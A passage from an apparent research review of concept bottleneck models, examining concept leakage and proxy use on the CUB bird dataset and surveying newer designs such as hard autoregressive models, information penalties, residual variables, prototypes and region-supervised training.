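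Image-level labels are better for every test that uses true concepts, because class-level labels can describe parts that are hidden in the image and can reveal the species. Saralajew and colleagues use probes to examine how much this affects the bird benchmark.

No published comparison yet shows which measurements best predict both whether a model's concepts can be corrected safely and whether the model attends to the right part of the image. Such a comparison would need models in which leakage and the use of proxies vary independently, including some with only one of these faults. Researchers would record every measurement first, then correct one concept, several, and all of them. They would also change individual parts of the images and check whether only the matching concept scores changed.

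Generated images would make this feasible. *Measuring What Matters* provides 7,680 cartoon robots with nine yes-or-no body parts and a known rule that assigns each robot to one of two types. Researchers can change a robot's feet without altering anything else, control which parts occur together in training, and leave concepts off the list. If CTL predicted the harm from corrections well but did not predict how the model responds to changed feet, that would confirm that leakage and proxies need separate tests. If heat maps failed to predict that response, they would be poor evidence that a concept score depends on the part it is named after.

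## Where the accuracy on the bird benchmark comes from

Most of the evidence on all sides comes from the CUB bird photographs, where published models identify more than 70% of the birds and get about 95% of the concepts right. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where those accuracies come from and concluded that neither shows whether a model looks for the concepts it names. Much of their argument depends on how people made the labels.

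### Two sets of labels for the same photographs

Wah, Branson and colleagues had five crowdworkers mark the body parts in each photograph, but only one answered the attribute questions (*Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*). That worker could label an answer a guess, probable or definite, or record that the part wasn't visible. These answers are the image-level labels, which Koh and colleagues turned into the class-level labels by majority vote. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), this step can make models less fair.

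Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, and Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, found 82.5%. Restricting the comparison to the answers workers were most certain of removed nearly half of the pairs but raised agreement to only 84%, so doubtful answers aren't the main cause of the disagreement.

Some disagreements arise because a branch or the bird's pose hides a part. Others arise because males and females of a species look different and the majority vote keeps only the more common label. Workers also make mistakes. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present and the class-level label is "no". A hidden part usually leads the worker to mark a concept as absent when the class-level label is "yes", so hidden parts probably explain no more than about a third of the cases.

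The 82% also includes many easy agreements that a concept is absent. Bader and colleagues looked at 17 attributes in species whose class-level label is "yes", and found that workers had marked the attribute in only 57.5% of the photographs. This makes it harder to have people check a model's concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to limit its user study to test photographs in which every relevant body region was visible.

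### Getting every concept right without looking for any

Let $t(y)$ be the list of 112 class-level labels for species $y$. A model can guess the species, $\hat y(x)$, and copy out its list:

$$g(x)=t(\hat y(x))$$

Whenever the guess is right, all 112 concepts are right, although the model has looked for none of them. A wrong guess costs little, because similar species share most of their attributes. Suppose a model identifies 75% of the birds, and each wrongly chosen species shares 80% of its labels with the right one. Its concept accuracy is then

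$$0.75+0.25\times 0.80=0.95$$

This is about what published models score. The match doesn't prove that they work this way, but concept accuracy can't rule it out.

The models' outputs resemble the concept lists for each species. A CEM's rounded scores differ from the list for the bird's species on about 6 of the 112 concepts, while the workers' answers differ on about 20. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model reporting only what is visible would agree with the class-level labels about 82% of the time, and that a model needs cues to the species to score much higher.

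That argument depends on one worker's answers being correct. A careful birder would sometimes agree with the majority instead of that worker, so a faithful model might well score above 82%. Consistent with this, the audit also found that standard models and CEMs trained on image-level labels matched those labels on 80% of test pairs but the class-level labels on 84%. Training may have averaged out the workers' mistakes, though these models may also have learned to recognise the species.

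### How much the true concepts reveal

To estimate how accurate a model could be if it used only the concepts, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from the 112 image-level labels, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time. Marcou and colleagues' linear classifier reached 84.9% from just 22 class-level labels. Those 22 labels are more informative because they are assigned by species, so every bird of a species has the same ones, while image-level labels record what was observed of an individual bird.

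Accuracy could exceed 37.5%, because an image network may detect differences of degree that a yes-or-no answer leaves out, and a better method could extract more from the same kind of answers. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, simulated a bird guide that asks yes-or-no questions. When users' answers matched the species lists exactly, about eight questions were enough to identify any of the 200 species. With real workers' answers, accuracy levelled off at around 20%, because a single inconsistent answer eliminated the right species. When the researchers instead modelled how often workers give each answer for each species, accuracy kept rising as the guide asked more questions.

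*Object Recognition with Human in the Loop Intelligent Frameworks* (2019) reports 66% accuracy for a model of this kind on an earlier version of the dataset with 288 yes-or-no answers. The photographs and questions differ, so this figure doesn't replace the 37.5%, but it does mean that a gap between 37.5% and 70% is by itself weak evidence of a fault. Saralajew and colleagues partly accept this. They call their figure the centre of a "reference band" and use it as a reason to examine the models directly.

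### Predicting the species from the scores

If a model relies only on its concept scores, those scores should be enough to reproduce its species predictions. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on jointly trained standard models and CEMs. They froze each model and fitted logistic regression probes to predict the species from the model's concept scores, from those scores rounded and, for CEMs, from the concept vectors.

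| Training labels and model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level, standard | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Class-level, CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Image-level, standard | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Image-level, CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

The "bypass gap", the difference between the first two columns of figures, is 7.2 points for CEMs with class-level labels and 15.3 points with image-level labels. The probe on the vectors recovers nearly all of the missing accuracy, so the vectors contain the extra information. Some gap is unsurprising given the design, but 15 points is a lot for a user to be unaware of.

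The standard model also has a gap, of 3.6 points with class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues first describe this as dependence on "non-concept pathways", then acknowledge that it may arise because the probe and the model's own label predictor are trained differently. The second explanation is better, because a standard model has no non-concept pathway. The same difference in training could account for part of the CEM's 7.2-point gap.

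Rounding makes almost no difference when the labels are class-level. The rounded scores still approximate a species list, so hard concepts would still reveal the species. With image-level labels, rounding brings the CEM's scores down to 38.8%, close to the reference, but leaves the standard model's at 52.1%.

Both models are less accurate with image-level labels, probably in part because those labels are noisy. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrupting 10% of the labels in CUB lowered accuracy by 16.6% and corrupting 30% lowered it by 51%, almost entirely because of errors in the concept labels.

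### Shrinking the patch a model can use

The probes show that the scores contain a great deal of information about the species. To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and colleagues built several models from one template. The network computes a feature vector $z_i(u,v)$ for concept $i$ at each position in the image, compares it with a learned vector $p_i$, and takes the best match as the score:

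$$s_i(x)=\max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\,p_i\big)$$

In most versions, the network was trained only on class-level concept labels, and a linear probe was then fitted to its frozen concept scores. The probe predicts the species from these scores alone, so no information from the image can bypass them.

The most important change was to reduce how much of the photograph each feature can draw on. In ResNet50, a common image network, a feature can draw on most or all of it. BagNet networks limit each feature to a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. The largest patch covers about 2% of the area of an image 224 pixels wide.

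| Network | Concept features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
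| BagNet, 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from beyond a local patch. The fall from 72% to 43% is consistent with that, but less accurate concept predictions could also explain it. A model that predicted every class-level label perfectly would let the probe identify nearly every species, so probe accuracy should fall when the concept predictions get worse. The number of wrong concepts per photograph rose from about 5 with ResNet50 to 11 with the 33-pixel patches and 27 with the 9-pixel ones, which are too small to show the shape of a bill or the pattern of a wing. BagNet also differs from ResNet50 in more than patch size, as the researchers point out, and they didn't test every combination of design choices.

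They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference and infer that the most restricted model's scores contain about as much species information as the true concepts do. But the 43% comes from class-level labels, while the reference comes from image-level ones. The same model reached 25% when trained on image-level labels.

The joint-training result is more convincing. Adding the label loss to the 33-pixel model raised probe accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Better concept prediction can't explain that rise, so the label loss must have pushed the scores towards whatever identifies the species and away from the concepts.

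A separate experiment concerned the length of the feature vectors. A standard model's concept score is

$$s_i(x)=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

where $g(x)$ is here the shared feature vector, $w_i$ is the weight vector for the concept and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths barely changed concept accuracy (82.8% to 81.6%) but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the lengths carry species information. Yet all the models in the table use only angles, and the ResNet50 version still allows 72%, so a model clearly doesn't need the lengths to encode the species.

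### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

A BagNet score comes from one known patch, so researchers can locate the model's evidence without the heat maps that Margeloiu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used. For the 33-pixel model, Saralajew and colleagues checked how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part. They counted only photographs in which the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted the concept.

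| Part that the concept describes | Class-level training | Image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, which are the same for every image of a species, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. This works because the patch that best identifies the species also best predicts all of its concept labels, and in birds that patch is often on the head.

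Image-level labels weakened the bias toward the head. The success rate for heads was 4.4 times the rate for bodies with class-level labels, and 1.3 times with image-level ones. But part of that change came from worse results on head concepts, and overall accuracy rose only from 42% to 48%. In a stricter test, the researchers compared parts that share a description, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly, and checked whether the winning patch was closer to the correct part. It was closer in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with image-level ones, compared with 50% by chance. Success rates for tails and legs remained very low with either set of labels, perhaps because these parts are small and at the edge of the bird.

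This experiment changes only the labels, so it is the audit's best evidence that class-level labelling itself encourages proxies. It also shows that restricting a model to small patches doesn't ensure that it uses the right patch.

### Blurring a part

Saralajew and colleagues also ran their blurring test, described earlier for CEMs, on the 33-pixel model. The table gives the average drop in a concept's score for each kind of blur, and the share of species predictions that changed when the correct part was blurred. The 33-pixel model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared between rows.

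| Model (class-level labels) | Right part | Unrelated part | Random area | Species predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

For the BagNet model, blurring an unrelated part had more than three times the effect of blurring a random area, as expected if the model uses one part as a proxy for another. Blurring the head lowered its scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring the relevant part lowered its scores for other concepts by only 0.135.

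The CEM's scores hardly moved, so someone watching them couldn't tell why a prediction had changed. But the audit doesn't report how often random blurs changed predictions, so some of the 19.4% may come from blurring itself rather than the loss of that particular part.

### Birds with one attribute changed

Bader and colleagues tested for the same problem with SUB, the set of synthetic bird images that Alshami and colleagues later used. Its 38,400 images combine 33 species with 32 attributes, for example a blue jay with a yellow crown. A second model and human reviewers filtered out failed edits. When Bader and colleagues showed one bottleneck model the yellow-crowned jay, it returned the exact concept list for an ordinary blue jay.

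They emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which is below chance. But a model that rarely answers "yes" would do badly on that measure even if it looked in the right place. It helps to compare how often each model answered "yes" to the new attribute and to the one it replaced:

| Model and training labels | "Yes" to the new attribute | "Yes" to the removed attribute |
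|---|---|---|
| Independent, class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Independent, image-level | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint, class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Joint, image-level | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

With class-level labels, the standard models were more likely to predict the removed attribute than the new one, which fits the idea that they reproduce a list of attributes for each species. Image-level labels made the independent model more likely to predict the new attribute than the removed one and narrowed the gap for the joint model, though they appear to make things worse if one looks only at the new attribute. The improvement is small, and people did far better than any of the models. The CEM's good result may not be typical, since Alshami and colleagues found that their CEMs predicted the new attribute 33% of the time and the removed one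 48%.

### What the competing views gain from the audit

A class-level label for "curved beak" means that the species usually has one, and the models predict these labels very well. People who trust human supervision can therefore point out that the models learned what they were trained to learn. But people who make this defence can't also claim that a score describes the bird in the photograph, which is how a user would interpret it.

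The audit's strongest evidence for leakage comes from joint training, which added species information while making the concepts worse, and from the CEM's vectors. The high probe accuracy of models with class-level labels is weaker evidence, because the true class-level values are almost enough to identify the species. With image-level labels, probe accuracies of 52% and 57% suggest leakage, but the amount depends on the 37.5% figure, which is uncertain.

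The best-supported view is that models read concepts from the wrong place, based on the evidence from the winning patches and the blurred parts. But changing the labels moved many of those patches towards the right part, which gives some support to the view that the data is to blame. The remaining failures on tails and legs suggest that better labels alone may not be enough, although noise in the image-level labels could also explain them.

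Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage is benign, and call CUB a case where the concept list is incomplete. That depends on which labels are used, because the class-level labels nearly determine the species, while the image-level labels appear to leave much of it undetermined. The audit also doesn't test corrections to the concepts, so it can't show whether the leaked information does harm.

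### A dataset that could decide between them

All of these results come from one dataset with unusual labels. Some of the alternatives share its main defect, which is that concepts are labeled by class rather than by image. Marcou and colleagues note that this is true of AwA2, the collection of animal photographs. PartImageNet labels the parts in each image instead, and the accuracy of soft models there is much clearer evidence of leakage than the gap on CUB. But it has only a few coarse parts, so we can learn little from it about models whose concepts nearly determine the label.

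A better dataset would have several knowledgeable annotators for each image, who record only what they can see. Attributes would vary within each class and combine freely in the training images, so that no class has a fixed list of attributes. The dataset would also mark the location of every part. A known rule would determine the class label, so that researchers could remove concepts and know exactly how much information was missing. Bader and colleagues' pictures meet some of these conditions, but each changes only one attribute, and they are used only for testing.

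The views imply different results for models trained on such data. If the labels cause the problem, the concept scores should depend on the correct body part, even for tails and legs. If leakage comes from soft scores and joint training, probes should still find more information about the label than the true concepts contain. If leakage is benign, correcting a concept should help a leaky model about as much as it helps a hard one.

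## Whether new designs keep concepts to their meaning

Most researchers who agree that these failures occur have tried to fix the model instead of the labels. Nearly all of their designs limit the information a concept score can contain, and only a few control which part of the image the score comes from.

### Making hard concepts accurate enough to use

Hard concepts were the obvious remedy for leakage, but hard models had been less accurate than soft ones. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to close that gap, which they attributed to concept lists that omit information the label depends on and to predictors that score each concept separately. A soft model can compensate for both through leakage. If a hard model could get the same information openly, the accuracy gained from leakage would no longer justify its drawbacks.

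Their hard model doesn't simply round its scores. It treats each score as the probability of a "yes", draws $M=200$ complete lists of yes-or-no answers, and averages the resulting label predictions:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p\big(y\mid c^{(m)}\big),\qquad c^{(m)}\sim p(c\mid x)$$

The label predictor learns only from true concepts. For the invented cat that scores 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for tail, about 96% of the lists drawn contain both concepts. The label predictor has learned that animals with both are as often cats as dogs, so its prediction stays close to 50–50, and the small difference between the scores doesn't help it identify the cat.

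To capture relationships between concepts, the researchers used an autoregressive predictor, which goes through the concepts in a fixed order and predicts each from the image and the answers already drawn:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{k} p(c_k\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

For example, if an animal must have either fur or scales, this predictor samples an answer for fur and then gives the opposite answer for scales.

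Corrections are harder in this design, because a person may correct a concept that comes late in the order. The model fixes the corrected concepts, $S$, at their true values $c_k^*$ and draws the others in order. It then weights each list by how probable it finds the corrected values, given the answers before them:

$$w=\prod_{k\in S}p(c_k^*\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

If someone confirms that the animal has scales, every list with fur gets a weight of 0 and every list without fur gets a weight of 1, so correcting the scales also rules out fur.

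### A side channel that can be switched off

Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, learned from the label loss, to capture information missing from the concept list. They used 20 of these concepts for hospital records and 100 for birds. A user can switch the side channel off to get a prediction based only on the named concepts. A small extra network then predicts the unnamed concepts from the named ones, without using the image.

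Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

For the four invented birds, the concepts supply 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the species, so completeness is 0.75. A value of 1 means the image adds no information about the species once the true concepts are known.

The researchers tested the autoregressive predictor on the bird photographs and on 796,250 time steps from the records of 17,289 hospital patients. For the hospital task, they used 22 concepts derived from vital signs, such as "severe fever", to predict a warning score from 0 to 15. In the table, a concept prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right.

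| Model | Hospital concepts | Hospital label | Bird concepts | Bird label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint ($\lambda=0.1$) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model was the best on the hospital data and within a point of the best soft model on the birds. Havasi and colleagues report the effect of corrections as curves, which show the autoregressive model doing best on both datasets while the sequential and joint soft models got worse.

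The bird results overstate the advantage of hard concepts. The soft independent and hard models train their concept predictors on the same objective, so they should predict concepts equally well, as they do on the hospital data. On the birds, however, the researchers trained the soft models for 60 passes through the data and the hard model for 150, and gave the hard model a larger label predictor. When *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* retrained these models for 100 passes each, the hard and soft independent models both predicted 95.6% of individual concepts correctly. The hard model identified 64.4% of the birds and the soft independent model 63.9%. The autoregressive model kept its lead, at 76.1%.

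Part of that lead may come from the class-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same concepts. Once the first few answers narrow a bird down to one species, they also determine the remaining answers. The original autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right on 81.4% of photographs and the species right on 81.7%, which is consistent with the model picking a species and filling in its list. Predicting concepts from one another also builds proxies into the design, since the model can base its answer about the wing on its answer about the beak.

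Havasi and colleagues also tested the models with some of the concepts withheld from training. With the side channel on, the hard model was as accurate as the soft joint model. With the side channel off, it was as accurate as a model that never had one. Corrections still worked, although on the birds they were less effective when training had included only one or two groups of concepts. They conclude that the side channel holds exactly the information that a soft model leaks. Equal accuracy doesn't establish this, because two models can be equally accurate using different information.

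The completeness score on the birds reached 1 before the researchers had supplied all the concepts. They explain that a label can describe a belly that the photograph doesn't show, so extra concepts can help identify the species even when the image provides no further information. The score therefore depends on the labels as well as on the choice of concepts.

### Showing the user where a model leaks

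Parbhoo, one of the three researchers behind the side channel, later acknowledged its main weakness, which is that unnamed concepts are hard to interpret and may overlap with the named ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) makes this point and proposes an alternative that permits leakage but shows where it occurs.

The method first fits a decision tree to the true concepts. For the invented birds, this tree separates C and D but leaves A and B together, because both have a curved beak, a red wing and no spots. The method then tries to split each remaining group further, using the soft scores of the concepts that led to it. It keeps the same minimum group size, so any new split must come from the extra information in the scores. The leaky beak predictor gives every A a score of 0.95 and every B a score of 0.85, so a cut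 at 0.90 separates them. This split adds one bit of information for half of the birds, or half a bit on average, which is the amount the concepts lack.

A birder could then see that the model uses wing color to tell C from D, but leaked information to tell A from B. But the new branch would be labeled "curved beak above 0.90", which doesn't explain how the two beaks differ.

### Whether hard concepts leak

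Havasi and colleagues describe hard models as resilient to leakage. In two well-known counterexamples, Mahinpei and colleagues found that many meaningless hard concepts can together predict a label well, and Saralajew and colleagues point out that a hard list of class-level concepts can identify the species. Both show that a hard model can be accurate without its concepts being a sensible basis for the decision, but neither is leakage in the strict sense, because a concept's true value can't contain more information than itself.

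Hard concepts can leak in the strict sense if the model makes mistakes that help predict the label. Suppose a model reports that every bird of species B lacks a curved beak and gets everything else right. B's list is now "no, yes, no", which no other species has, so a label predictor can identify all four species. Only one answer in twelve is wrong, for a concept accuracy of 92%. Joint training could reward such a mistake, but independent training doesn't, because it trains the label predictor only on true concepts, which never include that list. Havasi and colleagues' protection against leakage therefore comes from combining hard concepts with independent training.

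*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* offers weak support for this. It reports the oracle impurity score, which measures extra information about other concepts. On the bird data, the score was 4.3% for jointly trained hard models and 3.8% for independently trained ones, but the difference is within the variation between runs. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also argues that hard models leak information through concepts irrelevant to the task.

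Another drawback of rounding is that it discards the model's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty without the leakage by using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. They left dropout on during prediction, ran the network many times, rounded each result, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

| Artificial task | Soft | Hard | Average of rounded runs | Average of unrounded runs |
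|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is clear but useless | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 83.7% |
| Doubt about the concept reveals the label | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

Averaging rounded predictions from several runs kept accuracy at chance when the concept was useless, and recovered most of the lost accuracy when uncertainty about the concept was informative. Averaging unrounded predictions still leaked information. The method works on the first task because the clusters are far enough from the boundary that all the runs give the same prediction. Closer to the boundary, the share of "yes" predictions varies with distance, as an ordinary soft score does, so the method reduces the opportunity for leakage but doesn't rule it out.

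### Penalising the extra information

Two designs from 2026 change the training objective instead. Almudévar and colleagues argue that standard training imposes no real bottleneck. Their "minimal" model adds a third term to the label and concept losses. This term penalises $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information about the image $X$ that remains in score $Z_j$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known.

For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty takes a simple form. The researchers add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score and pull the score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent:

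$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j\big(g_j(x)-t_j\big)^2,\qquad t_j=\begin{cases}+3&\text{if }c_j=1\\-3&\text{if }c_j=0\end{cases}$$

In the cat-and-dog example, the logits for fur and tail were 4.6 and 3.5. With this much noise, comparing the two would identify the animal just under 80% of the time. If the penalty pulled them to 3.1 and 2.9, the comparison would be right only about 56% of the time.

Almudévar and colleagues measured the effect by leaving some attributes off the concept list and estimating how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. The table compares a standard model with a minimal one at the strongest penalty. The first two datasets contain simple scenes with known factors, such as colour and orientation.

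| Dataset | Omitted information, standard | Omitted information, minimal | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

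The penalty removed all of the omitted information from the simple scenes but almost none from the everyday photographs. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably see the lost label accuracy as a sign of success, because the model should not have been able to predict those labels from its concepts.

The results with a weak penalty are less reassuring. On Shapes3D, it reduced the omitted information to 2.5%, but the model predicted every label correctly, while hard models predicted only about 30% correctly. The scores evidently carried the label itself, which this measure doesn't test for.

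In hard autoregressive models, the label predictor receives only yes-or-no answers for the concepts. The same measure is calculated from the scores behind those answers, and on MPI3D it gives 28.2%, as much leakage as in standard models. The label predictor's accuracy of 24.2% shows that the extra information in the scores didn't reach it.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises all the information that the predicted concepts $\hat C$ hold about the image, while rewarding what they reveal about the label. Apart from the concept loss, the researchers maximise

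$$I(\hat C;Y)-\beta\, I(X;\hat C)$$

They estimate the penalty in two ways and add it to six kinds of model. This is a blunter tool than the minimal model's penalty, because the predicted concepts depend only on the image and so

$$I(X;\hat C)=I(C;\hat C)+I(X;\hat C\mid C)$$

The first term on the right is the correct information the scores carry about the true concepts, and only the second is extra. The objective can also favour leakage. If a pair of scores leaks whether an animal is a cat or a dog, it adds one bit to each quantity. With the researchers' setting of $\beta=0.5$, the model gains one bit and is penalised by only half a bit.

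In their tests on the birds, the penalty lowered the soft joint model's oracle impurity score from 4.7% to 2.0% and raised its label accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%. The impurity score of independently trained hard models barely changed, from 3.8% to between 3.6% and 3.7%. The reductions are encouraging, but the score measures only information about other concepts, so it would miss the kind of leakage that this objective can reward.

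It is also unclear why the method works. The researchers tracked how much information about the image the models held during training, and some standard models held less than the penalised ones. They suggest that standard models discard useful features too, whereas theirs discard selectively. This may be right, but then the improvement can't come simply from lowering the quantity they penalise.

### Residuals that respond to corrections

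Penalties reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. In October 2026, Marcou and colleagues proposed keeping the extra information in unnamed residual variables and updating them when someone corrects a concept. In most designs with a side channel, the residual variables don't change after a correction, even if they contradict it.

Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of the concepts, $z_c$, and of the residual variables, $z_r$. It then draws yes-or-no values for both. After a correction sets the concept logits to $z_c^*$, the average of the residual logits moves from $\mu_r$ to

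$$\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c^*-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the concept logits before the correction, $\Sigma_{cc}$ describes how the concepts vary together, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ how the residuals vary with the concepts. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept's logit by 4 raises the residual's logit by 2. If the covariance is zero, the residual doesn't move.

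On the shortened concept lists, the model identified 68.2% of the birds and 91.8% of the animals before any correction. A similar model without residuals identified 49.0% and 68.4%. CEMs did somewhat worse than the new model on the birds and about as well on the animals.

These results and the large gains from corrections described earlier show that corrections can help a model that has a residual, but not that the new mechanism is responsible. The main comparisons don't include the same model with the covariance between concepts and residuals set to zero. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that this covariance may be small within any one image, in which case corrections would hardly change the residual. On the animal data, the first few corrections made concept predictions slightly worse overall, so correcting one concept can make predictions of others worse.

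Benign leakage is a goal of this design, which moves the extra information out of the named concepts instead of removing it. Like the penalties and hard concepts, the design doesn't restrict which part of the image a concept is predicted from. For example, a predictor that uses the bird's crown to predict "curved beak" satisfies the minimal model's penalty perfectly if its answer is always right.

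### Prototypes a person can inspect

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, tie concepts to visual evidence. Their model first cuts the image into parts with a segmentation network. It then compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, each made up of a small picture and a list of concepts. The model gives each part the concepts of the prototype it most resembles, as yes-or-no values, and the label predictor uses only those values.

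A person can check a table of prototypes to see whether the listed concepts appear in each picture. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" means "looks like either of these pictures". Halfway through training, the researchers replace every prototype with the closest real image part, so that the pictures stay recognisable. They also recompute each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so it can't contain anything the picture doesn't show.

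The model was slightly less accurate than a standard model, identifying 63.4% of the birds compared with 63.6%. On a task with celebrity faces, it reached 83.0% compared with 84.0%, and its concept accuracy was about three points lower.

The table also makes some mistakes easy to repair. Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on coloured digits with deliberately noisy concept labels, so some prototypes were wrong, such as a picture of one digit listed as another. Removing the wrong prototypes raised accuracy on clean test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a person can correct a concept for one image at a time but can't change what the concept means.

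Cutting the image into parts guarantees that a part's concepts don't depend on pixels outside it. But the user still doesn't know which features of the part made it resemble the prototype. A face might match a prototype listed as "heavy makeup, no beard, pale skin" because of its skin alone.

On the bird dataset, even the first guarantee fails, because the researchers treated the whole photograph as a single part. Each prototype is then a picture of a bird with a list of 112 concepts, and because the labels are class-level, every bird of a species has the same list. The model finds a similar bird and copies its list. This is the shortcut that Saralajew and colleagues warned about, although here the user can see it happening.

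### Training on the right region

Yan and colleagues used marked regions to train the concept scores themselves. Their model computes a map of evidence for each concept and averages it to get the score. Besides the usual losses, training has three objectives:

1. The features inside a marked region should match the concept for that region better than any other concept.
2. Evidence should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
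3. Blurring and scrambling the region should lower the score more than doing the same to another part of similar size.

The next table gives the trustworthiness score, the share of heat maps that peak on or near the right region. It includes the standard sequential and joint models and two of the new designs above, the minimal and prototype-grounded models, as Yan and colleagues adapted them.

| Design | Everyday objects | Object parts | Monuments | Artificial birds | Real birds | Faces |
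|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 52.0% | 55.7% | 64.5% | 88.2% | 56.2% | 85.9% |
| Joint | 45.1% | 59.5% | 49.5% | 69.7% | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| Minimal | 46.8% | 59.3% | 58.5% | 75.4% | 36.0% | 85.8% |
| Prototype-grounded | 46.2% | 50.9% | 62.2% | 60.4% | 51.7% | 73.0% |
| Trained on regions | 83.2% | 89.7% | 91.0% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.9% |

The minimal model scores higher than the joint model on three datasets and lower on the other three, with a large drop on real birds. Limiting the information in a concept score evidently doesn't make the model base that score on the right part of the image. The prototype-grounded model does worse than the sequential one on all six datasets, even though Yan and colleagues trained its segmentation network on the marked regions. However, heat maps may be poorly suited to a model built on prototypes.

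The last row's large lead is partly a result of the training, because this architecture's heat map is essentially the evidence map that the second objective trains. Removing regions is a fairer test. On average, removing the right region lowered the score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 without the third objective. Removing another region lowered it by at most 0.21. The scores therefore depend on the right region on some datasets, but the smallest drop, 0.20, is no larger than removing another region can cause.

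Marking regions takes a lot of work, but a model may not need many. With concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images, Yan and colleagues' model still had trustworthiness scores of 68% to nearly 100%. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each bird concept to one body part in advance and learns where the parts are. With part locations for well under 1% of the training images, its model located parts about three quarters as accurately as it did with all the part locations. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses no human concept labels and learns one typical local feature for each concept with the help of foundation models.

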